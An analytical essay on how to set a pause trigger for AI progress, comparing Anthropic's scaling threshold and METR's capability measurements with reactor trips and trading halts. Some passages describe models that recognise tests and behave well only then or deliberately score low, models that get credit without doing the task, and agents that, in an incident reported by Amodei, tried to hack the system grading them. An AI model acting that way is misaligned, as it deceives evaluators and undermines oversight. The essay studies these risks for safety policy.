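Reactor engineers can choose a trip point by working back from the damage they want to prevent, but nobody knows at what level of AI capability, or at what rate of progress, people would lose control.

Anthropic has one numerical threshold, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company reaches "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when capability is advancing, or is expected by the company to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause. Two looks like a round number, and there is no known reason why a doubling should be dangerous when a 1.8-fold speed-up isn't.

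Trading halts show that a stop can be useful without a physical limit. They are meant partly to protect the capacity of exchanges and clearinghouses, which people can estimate. AI companies could similarly base a threshold on how fast they can check their own work. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Suppose a safety review takes 11 weeks, about as long as METR's assessment did, and reviewers can vouch for a new model only if it handles tasks no more than 1.5 times as long as the last one did. Reviews could then keep up only if task length doubled no faster than once every 19 weeks. Anthropic puts the actual doubling time at roughly four months, or about 17 weeks, so progress would be slightly too fast. Choosing the limit of 1.5 would still take judgement, but reviewers could test it by checking how often they miss faults planted in a model's work.

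### A direct and independent measurement

A reactor's neutron detector responds directly to the chain reaction, and a company that doesn't run the exchanges calculates the S&P 500, the index whose falls can trigger trading halts. AI capability has no comparable gauge. The best-known substitute is METR's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

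Tests like this quickly become too easy to measure much further improvement. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to near the maximum in two years on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. On CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research, they went from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months. METR enlarged its own set of tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours in the spring. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

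New tasks are slow to build because people have to do them first to establish how long they take. The tasks also tend to be work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models on automatically checked answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much in messier work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

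Companies also do much of the measuring themselves. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also a factor just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

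METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

I don't think more argument over the published data could settle whether the true value is above the threshold of 2. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the answer depends on who decides, which under a voluntary policy is Anthropic. Engineers put a reactor's setpoint below the limit to allow for error, so a reactor would have tripped before the reading got that close. Anthropic set its threshold at 2 and then debated whether the true value was just above or just below it.

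A similar dispute had already arisen in May, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test, or deliberately score low. This further problem hardly arises when measuring pressure or temperature. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the company's alignment assessments. Scores can also be too high when a model gets credit without doing the task properly. METR's reviewers look for such runs and re-score them by hand.

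Outside evaluators with an employee's access would greatly reduce the conflict of interest, especially if the company doesn't pay them. (METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models.) They would help less with models that recognise tests. To address that problem, evaluators could watch what models do in ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. They could also combine measures that fail in different ways, as the rule adopted after Salem requires of backup trip systems, since extra written tests add little if a model can recognise all of them.

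### Enough past events to tune the threshold

Exchanges can estimate from past prices how often a 7% trigger will fire, but AI research has no past case of runaway self-improvement to calibrate a pause trigger against.

The short record of AI progress includes what could have been a false alarm. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A trigger set at a 1.9-fold speed-up would have fired, although AI was doing little of the research at the time. Anthropic's threshold guards against this because it also depends on the cause of the speed-up. But somebody has to judge the cause, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration.

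Forecasts haven't filled the gap. Mowshowitz notes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Reactor engineers have had few meltdowns to learn from either. They test components and study minor failures, and AI companies could learn from incidents in a similar way. In the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Amodei, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults could be capable of taking over the whole internet. This is one person's extrapolation from one event. Still, Salem's single-breaker failures were warnings too, and the plant treated them as minor repairs. A rule requiring labs to report such incidents and what they changed afterwards would start to build a record.

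### A stop faster than the danger

Control rods can shut down a reactor within seconds. An AI pause trigger works more slowly because someone has to test the models, interpret the results and get the company to act, all while capability keeps growing.

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and measuring it and then halting take three. In that time it grows by a factor of

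2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

The trigger must therefore be set at 1 ÷ 1.68 of the limit, or just under 60%. If doubling takes two months, the capability grows 2.83-fold during the delay, and the trigger must be set at 35%. Reactor engineers subtract an allowance for delay from the limit, but here you have to divide the limit by the growth during the delay, because the growth compounds.

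Three months is a realistic figure. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it doesn't measure every model. Its assessment of Anthropic, which relied on far more than test scores, took 11 weeks.

Measurement error lowers the trigger much further. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.24 times the estimate. If the true value could be that much higher than the reading, then

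trigger ÷ limit = 1 ÷ (1.68 × 4.24) ≈ 14%

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Trigger with a perfect test | Trigger with this much error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35-fold | 74% of the limit | 18% of the limit |
| 4 months | 1.68-fold | 59% | 14% |
| 2 months | 2.83-fold | 35% | 8% |

Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 100 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. With a perfect test, the trigger would be 59 hours, far beyond what METR can reliably measure. With this much error, it would be 14 hours, which Mythos Preview passed in the spring. If the readings were in fact accurate, development would stop at about 24 hours, about eight months earlier than necessary. People who doubt the danger would reasonably call that a spurious trip.

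More accurate tests would help more than faster ones. If the true value were at most twice the reading, the trigger would rise from 14% to 30% of the limit. Halving the delay would raise it only to 18%.

This arithmetic assumes a steady doubling time, but self-accelerating research would shorten it. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through the delay, capability would grow 2.18-fold, and the trigger would have to be set at 46% of the limit instead of 59%, even with a perfect test. Whoever sets the trigger should therefore use the shortest doubling time that seems plausible over the next few months, not the latest measured one.

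AI developers do have one advantage over reactor operators. Much of a model's capability comes from separate training runs, so a company can decide whether to start a run instead of having to interrupt it. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A trigger could act on that forecast, much as rules on engineered viruses act on forecasts, without waiting for tests of the finished model. The forecast would have some error and would miss what reinforcement learning adds. It also wouldn't help with trouble from models already in use, and Gruetzemacher warns that some of that trouble could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

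### A safe resting state

Stock trading can stop for 15 minutes without much harm. A reactor needs cooling for days after it trips, but its decay heat keeps falling.

Trained models persist through an AI pause, so companies can keep running them and thieves can copy them. Researchers also keep what they have learned, which creates the overhang that Larsen and colleagues describe. Suppose a one-year pause forbids larger training runs but allows research, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as useful by the end of the year (an invented figure). The first run after the pause then gets the whole threefold gain at once.

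A pause has to specify whether it covers research and the internal use of existing models as well as training. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, and a ban on only new training runs would let that research continue.

How safe a pause is depends on when it starts. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. If that's right, pausing then would have been fairly safe, provided that companies kept guarding and monitoring the models, much as a nuclear plant keeps its cooling pumps on after a trip. But a pause that started a year later might not be as safe. Waiting for certainty could mean pausing after dangerous models have been built, which is a good reason to accept more false alarms from an AI trigger than from a trading halt.

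### One authority over every operator

The NRC can shut down any commercial reactor in the United States but none abroad. That limit hardly weakens U.S. reactor trips, because shutting down a reactor in New Jersey doesn't make one in another country more dangerous.

Anthropic argues that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab is in the lead. A less cautious rival could then reach a dangerous level of capability first. A law requiring every lab in a country to pause would solve this problem among domestic competitors, but not foreign ones. If the country's labs are six months ahead of their foreign rivals and all pause for three months, they lose half their lead.

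Foreign governments would also need readings that mean the same thing at every lab, and the companies' published figures so far don't provide them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

The best reply is that a national pause can still be worthwhile if it is shorter than the country's lead over its rivals. Its labs could spend the time on safety and resume while still ahead. That requires a good estimate of the lead, which is hard to get when the strongest models on both sides may be unreleased. The pause could also last only a few months, even if the safety work isn't finished. A longer pause would require the rivals to stop too, and some way to check that they had.
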